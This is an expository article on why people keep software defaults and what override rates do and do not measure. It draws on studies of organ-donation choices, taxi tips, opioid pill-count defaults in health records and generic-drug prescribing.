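# Default-Acceptance Interfaces and How Often People Override Them

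## Why people keep a default, and what an override rate counts

Decision-support software recommends, for example, what drug dose to give, what risk level to assign, or whether to pay a claim. In many of these systems, the recommendation is also the default, the option that takes effect if the user changes nothing. An override occurs when the user replaces or rejects the recommendation, and the override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations the user could have overridden. A low rate may mean that users agree with the recommendations, but it may also result from an interface that makes overriding them inconvenient.

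In an invented example, a caseworker at a benefits office opens a file whose priority field already reads "Low". One click on the Accept button closes the file and opens the next. To change the priority to "High", she has to pick the new level from a menu, choose a reason code, type a sentence of explanation and wait for a supervisor to countersign. This is a default-acceptance interface, meaning one where accepting the default takes less effort than changing it. The extra clicks, typing and waiting are the override cost, or friction, and the rule that she must explain her change is a justification requirement.

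Her screen combines two designs that also occur separately. A pre-filled recommendation puts a value in the field, and overriding it may take no more than typing over it. One-click approval lets her accept with a single button, sometimes for a whole batch of files at once. If the office removed the menu or moved it three pages down, the override path would be missing or hidden, and her override rate would be near zero whatever she thought of the recommendations. Under an opt-out design, the letter to the claimant goes out on Friday unless she cancels it, so a caseworker on holiday accepts everything. The natural comparison for these four designs is an active choice, a screen with nothing pre-selected, where she must pick a level before continuing.

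### Three reasons to leave it alone

Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, give three reasons why people keep a default. The first is effort. Accepting requires none, while changing requires a form, a stamp, or an unpleasant decision. The second is implied endorsement, since people may read the default as advice from whoever set it. The third is loss aversion. People treat the default as what they already have, so switching means giving something up, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

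Only some of these reasons change the user's opinion. If the caseworker keeps "Low" to save effort, she still thinks "High" is right. Endorsement and loss aversion change what she prefers, so that "Low" comes to look like the better answer. The system logs an acceptance in either case.

An acceptance rate can be a badly misleading measure of what people prefer, as car insurance shows. New Jersey gave drivers a cheaper policy with a limited right to sue unless they asked for the full right, and Pennsylvania did the reverse. Johnson and Goldstein report that 79% of New Jersey drivers kept the limited policy and 70% of Pennsylvania drivers kept the full one. An official in either state could have cited the state's rate as evidence that most drivers agreed with its choice. Drivers in the two states may want different things, but an experiment that assigned people one of the two policies as the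 default found the same pattern, with 53% choosing the full right to sue when it was the default and 23% when it was not.

### The organ-donation experiment

Organ donation is the best-known case, and unlike the insurance figures, it includes a group with no default. Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group was told that residents are not donors unless they say so (opt-in), and another that residents are donors unless they say otherwise (opt-out). A neutral group had to choose without a default. Changing the answer took one mouse click. Under opt-in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% under opt-out and 79% in the neutral group.

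The 79% who chose donation when there was no default matters more for interpreting an override rate than the gap between opt-in (42%) and opt-out (82%), which most accounts emphasize. The 82% who accepted the default under opt-out mostly agreed with it, since nearly as many people chose donation without a default. Under opt-in, however, 58% accepted "not a donor", an option that only 21% picked when they had to choose for themselves.

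Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, reran the experiment with 1,446 people across the three conditions. Their screen resembled the one in the benefits office, with a pre-selected answer, a Next button, and one extra click to choose the other answer. The default effect was considerably smaller but still present. Donation rates were 62.5% under opt-in, 73.5% under opt-out and 69.7% with no default.

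| Experiment and default | Kept the default | Chose the same option with no default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, donor by default | 82% | 79% | 3 points |
| Original, not a donor by default | 58% | 21% | 37 points |
| Replication, donor by default | 73.5% | 69.7% | 3.8 points |
| Replication, not a donor by default | 37.5% | 30.3% | 7.2 points |

The 37 points came from groups of about fifty people, so the replication's 7 points are the safer guide. The 3.8-point gap could be due to chance in groups of that size. Chandrashekar and colleagues also tested a second scenario, signing up for further health surveys, and found no default effect, with 61.1% consenting under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out. The wording of the question had a much larger effect there, as 91.7% consented under a positive phrasing and 28.9% under a negative one.

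Johnson and Goldstein argue that switching with a single click takes so little effort that effort is largely ruled out as the cause of the difference in the organ-donation case. But a default also lets people skip the effort of thinking about their own death, which a single click doesn't remove. In Johnson and Goldstein's comparison of European countries, nearly 60 percentage points separate the opt-in from the opt-out group. They attribute this larger gap to the greater effort of switching, which takes forms, phone calls or letters there. This is plausible, but the consent figure for opt-out countries counts everyone who never got in touch, including people who never thought about the matter.

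### How large the effect is across studies

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 data sets with 73,675 participants, each comparing an opt-in with an opt-out version of a choice. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), where d is the difference in standard deviations. In the 38 data sets with a yes-or-no choice, switching the default shifted choices by an average of 27 percentage points. Results varied widely across the 58 data sets. Ten showed no statistically significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

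The 27 points are the difference between results under two opposed defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues left out studies that compared a default only with a forced choice, so we can't use their figure to calculate the share of acceptances that users did not want. To find out why some defaults work better than others, they had two coders rate how strongly each study's design would trigger effort (the ease of sticking with the default), endorsement and the sense of already owning the default. Endorsement and ownership were associated with larger effects, but effort was not (b = –0.05, p = 0.75).

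That is weak evidence against friction as a reason people keep defaults, because the coders worked from descriptions of the studies, their ratings agreed only moderately, and very few studies had measured how long people took to respond. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average effect of d = 0.67 for interventions that made an option more inconvenient, which suggests that friction does matter. But this evidence is also weak, since the average rests on five effects and has an interval from 0.14 to 1.19.

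Researchers also dispute all such averages because defaults are a kind of nudge, a change in how options are presented that leaves every option open, and journals publish successful nudges more readily than failed ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, corrected a collection of 447 nudge effects for this bias, and the average fell from 0.43 to 0.04. For "structure" interventions, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with an interval from zero to 0.43, and the evidence favoured neither an effect nor the absence of one. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, used another method and also found an average of about zero. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, reports that a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses gives a small positive effect,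 which is statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction.

Critics of these corrections object to the averaging. In *Meaningless Means #1*, on the blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) note that the collection combines studies of bedtime text reminders with studies of larger pasta portions. They argue that the true average could be zero only if well-known large effects, such as those of defaults, were not real or if other nudges backfired enough to cancel them out. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero mean to an assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their centre, although 91% of the observed effects are positive. A method without that assumption estimates the average of the positive effects at d = 0.37, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

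Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own checks on the default studies and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when studies differ this much. The preregistered replication of the organ-donation experiment is better evidence than any of the pooled figures. It found an effect of 11 points between opposed defaults, well short of 27, and no effect in the health-survey scenario. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, reports that whether a nudge works depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours, a finding that fits the neutral condition well.

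### A model of the override

Let L be the loss that a user expects, by her own lights, from keeping the default instead of the option she prefers. Let c be the override cost in the same unit, say minutes or money. She disagrees with the recommendation when L is greater than zero, but she overrides it only when L is greater than c:

- disagreement rate = P(L > 0)
- override rate = P(L > c)
- friction acceptance = P(0 < L ≤ c)

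Friction acceptance occurs when a user prefers another option but accepts the default to avoid the effort of overriding it. The override rate equals the disagreement rate only if overriding takes no effort, or if every disagreement is large enough to be worth the effort.

Suppose the caseworker handles 100 files, disagrees with the recommendation in 20 and overrides it in 5. In the other 15 she accepts it but would rather have entered something else, so 15 of her 95 acceptances, about one in six, are friction acceptances. Her override rate is 5%, but she agrees with the recommendation in 80% of files, not 95%. A caseworker who disagreed in only 5 files and overrode all 5 would leave the same log. The override rate therefore gives only a minimum for disagreement, here 5%.

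In this model, if c is the same for every file, she overrides the five where she expects the most harm and lets small errors pass even when she notices them. Her overrides may drop to two if the supervisor's countersignature starts taking an hour, even if what she thinks hasn't changed. They may rise if the office abolishes the reason code, but never above 20.

So far the number of disagreements has been fixed, and the organ-donation results are a reason to doubt that it is. A recommendation can change the user's judgement before she reaches the buttons. L then depends on what she has seen, and the disagreement rate has two versions: one for a user who judges the file cold, and one for a user who judges it with "Low" already in the field. Say the caseworker would have chosen differently in 30 of the 100 files had she decided before seeing any recommendation. On seeing it she comes round in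 10 of them, still disagrees in 20, and overrides 5. Assume that no recommendation puts her off an answer she would otherwise have given. Her 95 acceptances then consist of:

- 70 cases of unaided agreement, where she would have chosen the same option without seeing the recommendation
- 10 cases of induced agreement, where the recommendation or default changed her judgement
- 15 friction acceptances

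Induced agreement may be sensible, since the recommendation may rest on records she has not read. But it is not an independent check on the system, so an office that cites her 80 agreements as 80 confirmations overcounts by 10.

Clicking Accept without looking may be common, and it doesn't fit neatly into this split. When she does this, she has no preference that friction could suppress. The click belongs with unaided agreement if she would have chosen "Low" on her own. Otherwise, the recommendation has replaced her judgement, and induced agreement is the closer label.

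The differences in the table above combine induced agreement with friction acceptance, because a group with no default gets no recommendation and needs no effort to override one. A later section describes designs that separate the two effects by varying the recommendation and the effort of overriding it independently.

### Eight million taxi tips

*Defaults and Decisions*, by Kwabena Donkor of Stanford's business school, estimates a version of this model using 8.6 million tips from New York's yellow taxis. The payment screen offered buttons for 20%, 25% and 30%, and a passenger who wanted to leave any other tip had to opt out of the menu.

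Donkor (2026) needed to know what people would tip without default buttons, to separate their preferences from the effect of the defaults. The paper's online appendix describes a survey of 607 people familiar with the city's taxis, who set the appropriate tip for various fares on a slider with no starting position. Their mean answer was 17.6%. Two weeks later, 402 of them guessed the group's average answer for a small bonus, and the mean guess was 18.4%. The main estimates use these guesses. Neither set of answers clusters strongly at 20%, 25% and 30%, but on actual trips 48.5% of passengers pressed the 20% button.

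The model has two costs. The deviation cost is the discomfort of tipping less than one thinks right, and it grows with the square of the shortfall. The opt-out cost is the effort of leaving the menu, which varies from passenger to passenger. A passenger opts out only if the opt-out cost is smaller than the gain from choosing a custom tip, which is the same rule as L > c. If the gain is Δ dollars, the probability of opting out is 1 – e^(–λΔ). The estimated λ is 1.46, which implies a mean opt-out cost of about 68 cents.

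By these formulas, if a passenger thinks 15% is the right tip on a $12 fare, leaving the menu is worth about 70 cents more to them than pressing 20%, and 64% of such passengers opt out. The other 36% press a button for a tip they consider too high, and each of those presses is a friction acceptance.

Donkor's central result is that 84% of default adherence comes from the interaction of two costs, the effort of opting out and the discomfort of under-tipping, and that neither can sustain it alone. If opting out took no effort, everyone would enter exactly the tip they wanted. If tipping too little caused no discomfort, the passenger in the example could save the whole $2.40 by leaving nothing, and about 97% would find that worth the effort. People stay on the menu because the buttons are close enough to what they think is decent that entering a different tip isn't worth the effort. The 84%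 therefore describes how the two costs combine, not the share of passengers who pressed a button but wanted something else, and the discomfort of under-tipping is specific to tipping.

A comparison within the same data bears more directly on override rates. In 2010 two companies supplied the card terminals in New York taxis, one with buttons for 15%, 20% and 25% and the other with 20%, 25% and 30%. On fares of $15 or more, which averaged just under $20 for both companies, 38% of passengers opted out of the lower menu and 50% out of the higher one. The difference reflects how far each menu was from what passengers wanted rather than how independent-minded they were. *Default Tips* (Haggag and Paci, 2014), a study of over 13 million rides, likewise found that higher suggestions had a large effect on tips but also led more customers to leave no tip on the card.

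Donkor finds little sign that the buttons also changed what people thought was the right tip. On the terminals without a 15% button, 12% of those who entered their own tip chose something close to 15%, against 3.6% on the terminals with the button, which looks like people typing in a figure they already had in mind. His estimates of both costs also stay roughly the same across a menu change in 2011. That second test is weaker than 8.6 million trips would suggest, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 402 survey respondents, and the margins of error on the deviation cost are wide. The model also predicts that 4.4% of passengers will press the 25% button, but 11.2% did. Perhaps people choose the middle button for reasons that the two costs leave out.

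The decision rule also applies to a nurse, a caseworker or a police officer, and so does the lesson that a little extra effort can keep people on an option they would not have picked. The numbers don't carry over, because the stakes and the effort differ. A passenger pays for a bad default himself, while the loss from a wrong priority level falls on the claimant, and the caseworker's L is whatever part of that loss she feels or will have to answer for. Overriding may require her to write a reason and take up a supervisor's time, while the passenger only has to tap a few times. Some drug doses are better than others, so a clinician has good grounds to let a recommendation move her, whereas a tip has no correct value that the terminal could estimate better than the passenger. Induced agreement ought therefore to be more common at work than in a cab.

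Experience makes people less likely to accept a default, while haste makes them more likely to. Hanna Hoover's study of the same city's taxis, as described by the University of Michigan School of Information, finds that default tips sway people more in unfamiliar settings. Ciciora (2021), in *Nudges for default decisions influenced by time constraints, study says*, reports four experiments on donations in which people with less time to decide favoured the default. This advantage shrank substantially, and in some cases reversed, for people with unlimited time. Professionals know their screens well but are often in a hurry. A clinician may have seen the same order form a thousand times and have only forty seconds for it, and only trials with clinicians can settle which effect is stronger.

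## Pre-filled pill counts in opioid prescriptions

Several hospitals have run trials of this kind on opioid prescriptions. When an emergency doctor wants to send a patient home with painkillers, she types the drug's name into the electronic health record, and the order form fills in the rest. In *Docs Given Updated Opioid Prescribing Habit*, Juan Carlos Montoy, an emergency physician who studies medical decisions, told Intagliata that "it'll prepopulate everything." One of the pre-filled fields is the number of tablets, say 20. To override it, the doctor needs only a moment to choose a different number and a few keystrokes to enter it, and she usually doesn't have to give a reason or get a second signature.

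The right number of pills depends on the patient and the injury. Leftover tablets may end up with someone who misuses them, while too few may leave the patient in pain at home. A pre-filled number also allows for partial disagreement, which a choice between "Low" and "High" does not. A doctor who sees 20 may want 18 or 6.

### Two emergency departments in California

Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings With Health Care Professional Patterns*, tested in two emergency departments whether the pre-filled number affects what clinicians prescribe. The default had been 20 tablets at UCSF Medical Center and 12 at Highland Hospital in Oakland, according to George (2020), in *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change*. Every four weeks, for twenty weeks, the researchers randomly reset it to 5, 10, 15 or a blank for three common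 opioids. The blank required an active choice, because prescribers had to enter a quantity themselves. The researchers did not announce the changes or the study to the clinicians, according to the trial's registration, copied in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *EMR Defaults to Nudge Opioid Prescribing*.

The analysis covered 4,320 prescriptions by 104 clinicians, including eight weeks before and eight weeks after the experiment, when the old defaults applied. Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020) gives the main result as 0.19 more tablets prescribed for each extra tablet in the default (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22). Raising the default by ten tablets would therefore add about two to the average prescription. The estimate falls to 0.08 (0.04 to 0.12) in a model with several variables, according to HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed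 Opioids* (2020), so the same change would add less than one tablet.

Healio also lists how each setting compared with the old default of 20:

| Number in the field | Fewer tablets per prescription than with 20 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.1 to 3.8 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0 to 2.2 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 1.7 to 3.4 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0 to 2.2 |
| Blank | 2.0 | 0.8 to 3.1 |

Prescribers chose two fewer tablets when the field was blank than when it showed 20, so the old UCSF default was probably raising prescriptions above what clinicians would have written unprompted. A default of 5 seems to have lowered them by about one tablet compared with a blank field, but this estimate comes from subtracting one row from another, and the intervals are too wide to give it much weight.

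Larger defaults did not always lead to larger prescriptions. Prescribers wrote 1.4 more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 12, and six of the fifteen pairwise comparisons showed no difference. The default of 12 doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because 12 and 20 were not randomly assigned. Each was the standing default at one hospital, so comparing them also compares two sets of doctors and patients. This may also partly explain why the estimate shrinks from 0.19 to 0.08. Among the randomly assigned defaults, 5 led to 1.8 fewer tablets than either 10 or 15.

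An average of 0.19 could come from two different kinds of behaviour. About one prescriber in five might accept the default while the other four ignore it. Or every prescriber might type her own number but shift it about a fifth of the way toward the default. In the second case, the override rate would be 100% even though the default had changed every prescription.

### High override rates alongside large effects

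Yale's hospital system cut its default opioid prescription from 30 pills to 12 in May 2017. Alexander Chiu and colleagues compared 1,447 procedures before the change with 1,463 after it. The share of prescriptions for 30 pills fell from 40% to 13%, and the share for 12 pills rose from 2% to 25%. The total amount of opioids prescribed fell by more than 15%.

After the default changed to 12 pills, prescribers overrode it in 75% of prescriptions, but 12-pill prescriptions became about twelve times as common. The override rate does not measure the default's effect, which is the share of prescriptions written for a given number when it is the default minus the share when it is not.

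Under the old default of 30 pills, the override rate was 60%, and making 30 the default raised its share of prescriptions by 27 points (40% against 13%). Under the new default of 12, the override rate was 75%, and making 12 the default raised its share by 23 points (25% against 2%). Overrides became more common, but the default's effect on choices stayed about the same size. Far more surgeons evidently wanted to prescribe 30 pills than 12, since 13% typed in 30 when it wasn't the default and only 2% typed in 12.

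Unlike Yale, two University of Pennsylvania emergency departments provide a comparison between a default and a blank field. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, studied 3,264 prescriptions for a common oxycodone combination. The old software required clinicians to enter the number of tablets. The new software listed 10 tablets first and 20 second. Clinicians could pick the 20, edit either entry, or click through to a database lookup, which had a separate default of 28. After the change, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6% to 43.3%.

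A pilot study, *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing*, added a 15-pill default at two sites and counted 15-pill prescriptions before and after. The increase at the site with the smaller effect could be due to chance (p = 0.28).

| Site and new default | Share at that number before | Share at that number after | Override rate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
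| Yale, 12 pills | 2% | 25% | 75% | 23 points |
| Penn, 10 tablets | 20.6% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 23 points |
| Pilot study, first site, 15 pills | 4.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% | 3 points |
| Pilot study, second site, 15 pills | 15.9% | 37.2% | 62.8% | 21 points |

If everyone at Penn who would have typed 10 into a blank field also accepted a pre-filled 10, and nothing else changed between the two periods, then about 21 of every 43 acceptances were unaided agreement. The other 22 or so would be either induced agreement or friction acceptance. At Yale, only 2 of every 25 acceptances matched what surgeons had chosen under the old screen. That share can't be used to estimate unaided agreement, because the old screen showed 30 and some surgeons would presumably have chosen 12 if the field had been blank.

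The average number of tablets at Penn did not change. Prescriptions for 11 to 19 tablets fell by 13.3 percentage points and those for 20 by 6.7, but those for fewer than 10 also fell, by 5 points. The default therefore moved prescriptions toward 10 from both directions. Clinicians who rejected that default and used the database lookup often accepted the 28 tablets pre-filled there. Half of all prescriptions above 20 tablets were now for exactly 28, compared with 4% before.

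### Prescribing was already falling

Chiu's Yale results and most of the Penn results come from comparing prescriptions before and after the new default. American doctors were becoming more cautious with opioids throughout these years, so some of the decline would have happened even with the old screens. Penn also replaced its whole record system when it introduced the default, so other features of the new software may have contributed.

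A general trend is a poor explanation for the jump in 10-tablet prescriptions that Delgado found. One hospital switched systems four weeks before the other, and during that time its share of 10-tablet prescriptions was 27.8 percentage points higher than the other's. Prescriptions for fewer than 10 tablets also became rarer, which growing caution about opioids would not explain.

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomly assigned 32 primary care sites and 4 emergency departments in the Bronx to a 10-tablet default or to the existing screen, which typically showed 30 or a blank. The trial covered 21,331 patients. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by 15.8 percentage points at the sites with the new default, from 38.3% to 54.1%, and by 7.6 points at the sites that kept the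 existing screen, from 28.4% to 36.0%. After adjustment, Bachhuber and colleagues estimated the default's effect at 7.6 points (95% interval 6.1 to 9.2). A before-and-after comparison at only the sites with the new default would have given about twice that effect, because it would have included the underlying trend.

Their result for average prescription size is less certain. They report a reduction of 2.1 tablets, but the raw average fell less with the new default (6.9 tablets) than without it (10.4). The reduction appears only after they adjust for differences between sites, prescribers and patients. A few very large prescriptions can shift an average, so the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer is the better guide.

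The longest follow-up has no comparison group. In *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions*, Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues (2024) tracked 191,379 procedures in the Yale system from the 2017 reduction in the default through the end of 2021. The average prescription shrank from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets to 21. The share of prescriptions above the default fell from 67.9% to 41.6%, while the share at the default rose from 14.2% to 23.8% and the share below it rose from 17.8% to 34.6%.

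Coppersmith and colleagues present this as a benefit of the default that kept growing for years. The default does not easily explain the rise in prescriptions below 12 tablets, though, because a surgeon who wants to save effort or trusts the hospital's number would prescribe 12. Surgeons were probably becoming more cautious for other reasons too, since the number of opioid prescriptions across Connecticut fell by 20% over the same years. The 23.8% is also an imperfect acceptance rate, because the study sorted prescriptions by total drug strength rather than pill count. A surgeon who accepted 12 tablets of a weaker drug would count as having gone below the default.

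### Fifteen keystrokes

These studies show that defaults change prescriptions, but most did not measure the effort of overriding them. Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020) did so in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*. Two New York organisations, the academic practice Weill Cornell Medicine and a network of community clinics called the Institute for Family Health, set new opioid orders to 12 pills by default, a three-day supply in line with federal guidance. A prescription that followed the guidance took 9 keystrokes and clicks. One that didn't took 24, or 15 more, but required no justification. Two staff members estimated these counts by walking through the order form, rather than by logging what prescribers did. An order for 6 pills also counted as following the guidance, though the prescriber would have had to type over the 12.

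Just before the change, about 12% of prescriptions at Weill Cornell were for three days or less. That share rose to 31%, according to the study's abstract, but the estimated effect of the new default was 11 percentage points (95% interval 8.5 to 13.9) after allowing for the existing upward trend. At the community clinics, where about 44% of prescriptions already followed the guidance, the estimated jump was 7 points and not statistically significant.

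Clinicians at the community clinics used to fill in blank fields, so every opioid order took 24 keystrokes. The redesign made a three-day supply easier to prescribe without making a longer one harder, so overriding the default took more effort than accepting it. Clinicians wrote 148 prescriptions that followed the guidance in the six months before the change and 147 in the six months after. The keystrokes needed for those prescriptions fell from 3,552 to 1,323, so clinicians saved time whether or not the default changed any decisions.

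Ancker and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which most of the clinicians who could follow the guidance were already doing so. Because more than half of the prescriptions still exceeded three days, this explanation works only if the clinicians had firm reasons for most of those longer prescriptions. In the earlier model, L would then be well above 15 keystrokes, so adding 15 keystrokes would change very little. The estimate is also too imprecise to show that nothing happened, since its interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of almost 17, a range that includes an effect as large as Weill Cornell's.

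The earlier screens may also explain some of the difference. At Weill Cornell, some drugs had previously defaulted to 7 or 30 days, so the redesign replaced a high default with a low one, whereas at the clinics the new default filled a blank field. As in the organ-donation experiment, results should differ more between two opposed defaults than between a default and a neutral screen.

Both organisations emailed prescribers beforehand to explain that the new number came from federal guidance. This gave prescribers a reason to trust the number, which was also easier to choose, so we can't attribute the 11-point change at Weill Cornell to saved keystrokes alone.

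### Surgeons who had not noticed

In October 2020, Chua, Thorne and colleagues lowered the default opioid prescription for teenagers and young adults having their tonsils out at Michigan Medicine from 30 doses to 12, deliberately without announcing it. A year later, they interviewed 16 of the 20 eligible surgeons, 11 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training), for *Surgeons’ Perspectives on Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* (2023). None of the surgeons had noticed the change. Ten had written at least one 12-dose prescription since then, and several of those ten believed the new default had made no difference to them.

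The surgeons said they kept defaults both to save effort and because they took them as recommendations. One resident described rushing between operations and said, "We're not gonna override things." Another said people think the pre-filled number is the right amount for the operation, adding of the record software, "We're very hardwired to believe Epic." Some also said they trusted the colleagues who had put the order form together. An attending physician, the senior doctor in charge of a patient's care, thought defaults carried little authority for him but a good deal for busy residents.

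These answers suggest that in many cases, prescribers accepted the default without preferring another number. One resident said that a default takes the decision out of your hands, so you don't have to work out the number yourself or ask the attending. When a resident has no number in mind, taking the one on the screen is closer to induced agreement than to friction acceptance, as with the caseworker who clicks Accept without looking.

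The finding that nobody noticed the change is weaker than it sounds. Residents spend only three months at a time on this service, and Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they could not limit the interviews to people who had used both versions of the form. A resident who arrived after October 2020 may never have seen the 30-pill default. A surgeon can also know that the form shows 12 pills without knowing that it once showed 30. In addition, the interviewer had led the trial, which may have encouraged polite answers about defaults. Still, Chua and colleagues note that most prescribers interviewed in the pilot study of 15-pill defaults were also unaware of the change and thought it had not affected them.

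Self-reports are therefore a poor way to measure how much a default influences people. If an office asked its caseworkers whether the pre-filled priority level affects them, they might honestly answer no and be wrong.

Chua and colleagues also asked how the surgeons would feel about having to justify each override. One attending thought it would usefully make him second-guess himself. A resident who might do 15 tonsillectomies in a day expected to find it annoying. Another attending said that giving a reason for 5% to 10% of prescriptions would be no trouble, but giving one for 80% to 90% would be. Surgeons at Yale overrode the new default in three-quarters of prescriptions, so a justification requirement there would have come close to the range this attending objected to.

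*Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether a default can change a prescriber's idea of a normal quantity. The study covered 2,468 prescriptions from a Memphis emergency department that replaced its 20-tablet default with a blank field in March 2018. The average prescription fell from 18.2 tablets to 15.4, and the median from 20 to 12. The estimated drop was about five tablets for emergency physicians, emergency residents and surgical attendings, but only 0.3 for surgical residents, which could easily be due to chance.

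The surgical residents stayed at 20 pills even after the field was left blank, which suggests that the effort of typing a different number was not all that had kept them there. Twenty may have suited their patients, many of whom had serious injuries. Lord and colleagues lean towards the view that the old default had shaped the residents' habits, because surgical attendings with similar patients did cut back. If so, the induced agreement outlasted the default. But this is another before-and-after study, at a single hospital, done while opioid laws were changing, and the researchers did not record how much pain the patients were in.

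The gap between the default and what prescribers want seems to matter here, as it did in the taxis. According to Lord and colleagues, the earlier *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) also found a drop in prescribing after the removal of a 20-tablet default, while two studies of removing a 15-tablet default found little change.

### Refills and pain

A lower default is an improvement only if patients still get enough medication. George points out that Montoy and colleagues did not track this. Most of the other evidence comes from refills, on the assumption that patients who run short will ask for more. In the Yale system, the share of surgical patients who got a refill within 90 days stayed between 18.3% and 19.9% from 2017 to 2021, while the average prescription shrank by about a third.

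Consultant360's *Postoperative Opioid Prescribing* describes a 2025 conference poster on a seven-hospital system that further lowered its default, from 12 pills to 8, in January 2023. Across 10,709 operations, the average prescription fell from the equivalent of 13.5 oxycodone tablets to 12.8. That is about 0.17 tablets for each one-tablet cut in the default, close to the unadjusted figure from California. Refills within 30 days rose from 23.2% to 25.5%, so some patients had probably received too little.

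In the Bronx trial, repeat prescriptions and emergency visits did not rise significantly overall. An exploratory analysis compared patients on schedule II opioids, the stronger ones that US law controls more tightly, with patients on weaker opioids. The new default raised repeat prescriptions by 4.8 percentage points more in the schedule II group, and emergency visits by 1.7 points more. Bachhuber and colleagues had not expected the extra visits and suggest that undertreated pain may be the cause. If so, some prescribers accepted the default of 10 pills when they should have overridden it.

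A steady refill rate is limited reassurance that patients' pain is controlled, because asking for more tablets takes effort too. One of the Michigan residents said that patients who ring after hours often wait three to five hours for a call back. Some people will put up with the pain rather than ring, and their records will show no refill.

*Association Between Default Number of Opioid Doses in Electronic Health Record Systems* (Chua, Thorne and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of a new default of 12 doses after tonsillectomy, based on how many doses earlier patients said they had taken. Compared with a control group, the share of 12-dose prescriptions rose by 45 percentage points and the number of doses prescribed fell by 29%, with no change in patients' reported pain control or their use of health care for pain. The trial had only 237 patients, all recovering from tonsillectomy, so it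 supports a default of 12 doses for that operation but doesn't establish the right default for other conditions, such as a broken wrist.

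## Hospital orders that stand unless a clinician opts out or gives a reason

On an opioid order form, a doctor who disagrees with the default only has to type another number. Hospitals also place whole orders by default, such as a blood test or a visit from a specialist. Overriding one of these may take a single click, or it may require the clinician to answer a message before a deadline, type a reason that colleagues can read, or phone another department because the software won't accept the order. If effort explained most acceptance, overrides should become rarer as the effort increases.

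### A checkbox for brand-name drugs

In November 2014, the University of Pennsylvania Health System added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to its prescription screen. If a generic equivalent existed, the prescription was for the generic unless the doctor ticked the box to prescribe the brand-name version.

Mitesh Patel and colleagues compared prescriptions for ten common conditions before and after the EHR default display changed. Generics rose from 75.3% of prescriptions to 98.4%, according to Pharmacy Times' *Generic Prescribing Increases with EHR Default Display Change*. Penn Medicine's *Default options increase generic prescribing rates* reports that the effect was still there two and a half years later.

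Doctors overrode the generic less than 2% of the time under the new design, whereas doctors in the same health system had prescribed the brand a quarter of the time on the old screen. If nothing else changed, about 23 of every 98 generic prescriptions under the new design would have been for a brand-name drug under the old one, so the low override rate doesn't show near-unanimous agreement with the generic.

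Doctors did use the checkbox when they had a reason to. Penn Medicine reports that they ticked it 22% of the time for Synthroid, a thyroid drug whose hormone levels differ from those of its generic version. Overriding took a single tick for every drug, so the gap between 22% and 2% must come from how much the choice mattered to them. In the earlier model, c stayed the same and L was larger. So it is unlikely that many doctors strongly preferred some other brand and gave it up to save a click. They probably had a weak preference or none, and had been picking brand names out of habit.

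Penn had already tried another design that put brand names one click away. According to Patel's paper, *Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (2016), internal medicine doctors who searched for a brand-name drug used to see the brands first and then the generics. The redesign showed only the generics and moved the brands to another tab. Generic prescribing rose by 5.4 percentage points, less than a quarter of the later increase with the checkbox. Both designs added one click, so the number of clicks can't explain the difference. Perhaps the checkbox did more because it applied to the finished prescription, so even a doctor who had picked a brand name prescribed the generic unless she also ticked the box. The comparison is loose, though, because the tab was used only in internal medicine, while the checkbox was used in every specialty.

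Pharmacy Times points out that neither Penn study accounted for how often patients ask for a brand-name drug. In a national survey, more than a third of physicians said they sometimes or often go along with such requests, so some of the earlier brand-name prescriptions may have reflected the patient's preference rather than the doctor's.

The checkbox figures also come from a before-and-after comparison. *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior* reports a better-controlled example from a health system that set its default supply of statins, which lower cholesterol, to 90 days. The share of statin prescriptions for 90 days rose from 70.7% to 91.7%. The adjusted increase relative to levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, was 20.3 percentage points, so a general move towards longer prescriptions explains almost none of the rise.

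Before that change, Black patients, patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and patients from poorer areas were less likely to get a 90-day supply. Afterwards those gaps disappeared, and the gap between Hispanic and non-Hispanic White patients shrank from 19.9 points to 6.9. Most doctors left the new default in place, which again suggests that they did not feel strongly about their earlier choices. If they had firm reasons for giving these patients shorter supplies, many would presumably have changed it back.

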